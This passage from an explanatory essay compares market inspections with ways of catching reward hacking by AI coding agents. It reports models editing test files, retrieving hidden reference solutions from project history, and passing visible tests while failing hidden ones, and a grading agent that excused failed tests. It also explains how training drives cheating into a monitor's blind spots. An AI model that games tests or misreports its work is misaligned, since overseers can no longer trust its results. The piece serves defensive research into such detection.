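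| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed the tests with no exploit flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with an exploit flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Total passes fell, as they would if the model had given up some successful cheats. But the monitor that penalised exploits also counted them, and any exploit missing from its list counted as an honest pass. The 0.6% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much cheating remained.

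Revising a detector can also make it worse. The Qwen team used an agent to grade whole software projects, but it sometimes judged code without running it, repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests. The share of tasks on which it picked the best project rose from 57.9% with the first version of its instructions to 67.4% with the fourth, then fell to 59.6% with the fifth, which had long lists of prohibited commands. Chance may explain part of these changes because there were only 104 tasks, but they are a good reason to test each revision before using it.

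### A check that agents are never scored on

A second check that never affects the agents' scores can show whether the main detector is still working. Training favours cheats that the main detector misses, but it doesn't favour evading the second check, so that check should stay about as accurate as before unless it shares the main detector's weaknesses.

Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of cheats and their mistakes are unrelated. A model trained against the first ends up using only cheats that detector misses, but the second still catches 90% of those. If the developer also penalises what the second detector finds, only cheats that both miss will survive. Both detectors will then report almost no cheating, whether or not the model has become honest.

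Using the second check to choose between finished models also makes it less informative, because the chosen model may just be the one whose cheating the check misses. Choosing once among ten models weakens the check far less than training against it for thousands of steps, but the effect of repeated choices adds up.

The Chilean mystery shoppers were a check of this kind. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak never told the agency which vendors had sold them hake, so vendors had little to fear from the shoppers, and many admitted that their "frozen" fish was fresh. In markets with inspections and no information campaign, sales of openly displayed fresh hake fell by 17.8 points, while sales of hake in any form fell by 13.0 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Without the shoppers, the agency might have thought its inspections worked better than they did. If the shoppers' reports had led to fines,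 vendors would probably have stopped selling to strangers. But the researchers had to let illegal sales they knew about go unpunished.

In programming, the second check is often a set of hidden tests. In *hacktrace* (2026), seven of ten training runs without a penalty for cheating produced models that passed the visible tests on at least 90% of problems but passed every test on only about 2%. Hidden tests can also miss cheating. In one case from *EvilGenie* (2025), a Gemini model modified the test file and its code still passed all the hidden tests.

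A detector that uses different evidence can catch exploits that the main one misses. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compared 500 good answers with 500 exploits that a reward model had also scored highly. The reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. A separate auditor, which read the reward model's internal activations, gave the good answers 0.89 and the exploits 0.21.

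### What people notice and what they let pass

People can notice kinds of cheating that nobody planned for. The researchers in Chile had not expected vendors to pass off fresh hake as frozen, and found out only because the shoppers mentioned it.

People can also leave a doubtful case open, whereas an automatic rule would have to call it cheating or not. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering agents, language models read every run, and the researchers then checked each suspected exploit by hand. They left 11 borderline cases out of the count, including one kind in which the agent briefly edited a local build script, and published them separately so that others could disagree.

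Discretion also lets leniency and favouritism back in. The Chilean ban covered frozen hake, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who claimed to be selling it, which gave vendors a reason to make the claim. The Qwen team found that people reviewing web pages tended to prefer ones that looked impressive but did not work properly. Giving them written criteria reduced this tendency.

An appeal system reserves careful review for disputed decisions, as MLB does by letting players challenge calls. But it depends on someone having a reason to object, as a batter does after a bad strike call. When a model passes a test by cheating, there is no opponent to object, so developers have to choose some passing answers to review, at random or with a detector's help. Akter and colleagues needed human spot-checks at only about 4% of their checkpoints, which took about 25 minutes per training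 run.

### Taking away the reason to cheat

An enforcer doesn't need to catch a violation that gains the agent nothing. In the running example, where compliance is worth 1, cutting the value of an undetected violation from 2 to 1.2 lowers the catch rate needed from a third to about 9%. Reducing the reward this way helps most against violations that the detector sometimes catches. In a blind spot, where the catch rate is zero, the enforcer has to remove the whole gain by cutting the violation's value to 1.

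In Chile, the information campaign reduced vendors' gain from selling hake by reducing demand. The fisheries agency sent letters to households, handed out flyers and put up posters asking people not to buy hake in September. According to Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, the campaign alone reduced sales of hake in any form by 13.1 points, almost exactly as much as inspections alone, although neither estimate was significant at the 5% level. Using both together worked no better. The campaign cost $4.98 per fish saved. The shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake in markets that had only the campaign, which makes sense because hiding fish from an inspector does not help a vendor whose customers no longer want it. The government expanded the campaign the following year, partly because it would have had to keep revising inspections as vendors adapted.

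AI developers can often remove the opportunity to cheat. *AuraForge* (2026) told coding agents not to look up the reference solution, but left it where they could find it. Agents retrieved it in 16% of 5,174 runs, and one model did so in up to 40% of its runs, mostly by searching the project's stored history. *AuraForge* then deleted the history and blocked internet access.

Results from *The Verification Horizon* suggest that removing answers makes looking for them less worthwhile. After the team removed later changes from the projects' histories, runs that searched the history passed 56.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. Runs that found a solution some other way passed 72.3% of the time. The comparison is imperfect, because agents may search the history mainly when they are stuck.

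Removing an opportunity to cheat can also get in the way of honest work. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), agents need the internet to install software and read documentation, so the model's developers could not simply cut off access. Instead, they blocked commands that combined a link to the project with a tool for fetching files, and found on manual inspection that this had effectively eliminated the cheating. But the block relies on detecting those commands, and it may have gaps that agents discover later.

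Withholding reward from detected cheating may not be enough to deter it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading code in a separate environment, cleaning the projects' histories and giving zero reward to solutions that a judge identified as successful hacks. If an honest failure also earns zero, a model that cannot solve a task loses nothing by trying to cheat. Developers can raise the penalty for cheating, but this makes false alarms more harmful. They can instead reward a model for reporting that it cannot solve a task, though it might then give up too easily.

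An enforcer can choose among these measures according to how agents are responding:

| Choice | Response it mainly addresses | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable inspection | Displacement to other times and places | Does not reveal what inspectors overlook |
| Random choice between rules | Gaming the measure | Identical people can get different decisions |
| Testing the detector on altered work | Gaming the measure | Misses exploits the alterations don't affect |
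| Revising the detector | Gaming the measure and displacement to new exploits | Takes constant work and can make the detector worse |
| A check that never affects scores | Concealment, and gaming the main detector misses | Some known violations go unpunished |
| Human review | Concealment and unforeseen gaming | Slow, and open to favouritism |
| Removing the gain or opportunity | All three, if no other route still pays | Can obstruct honest work |
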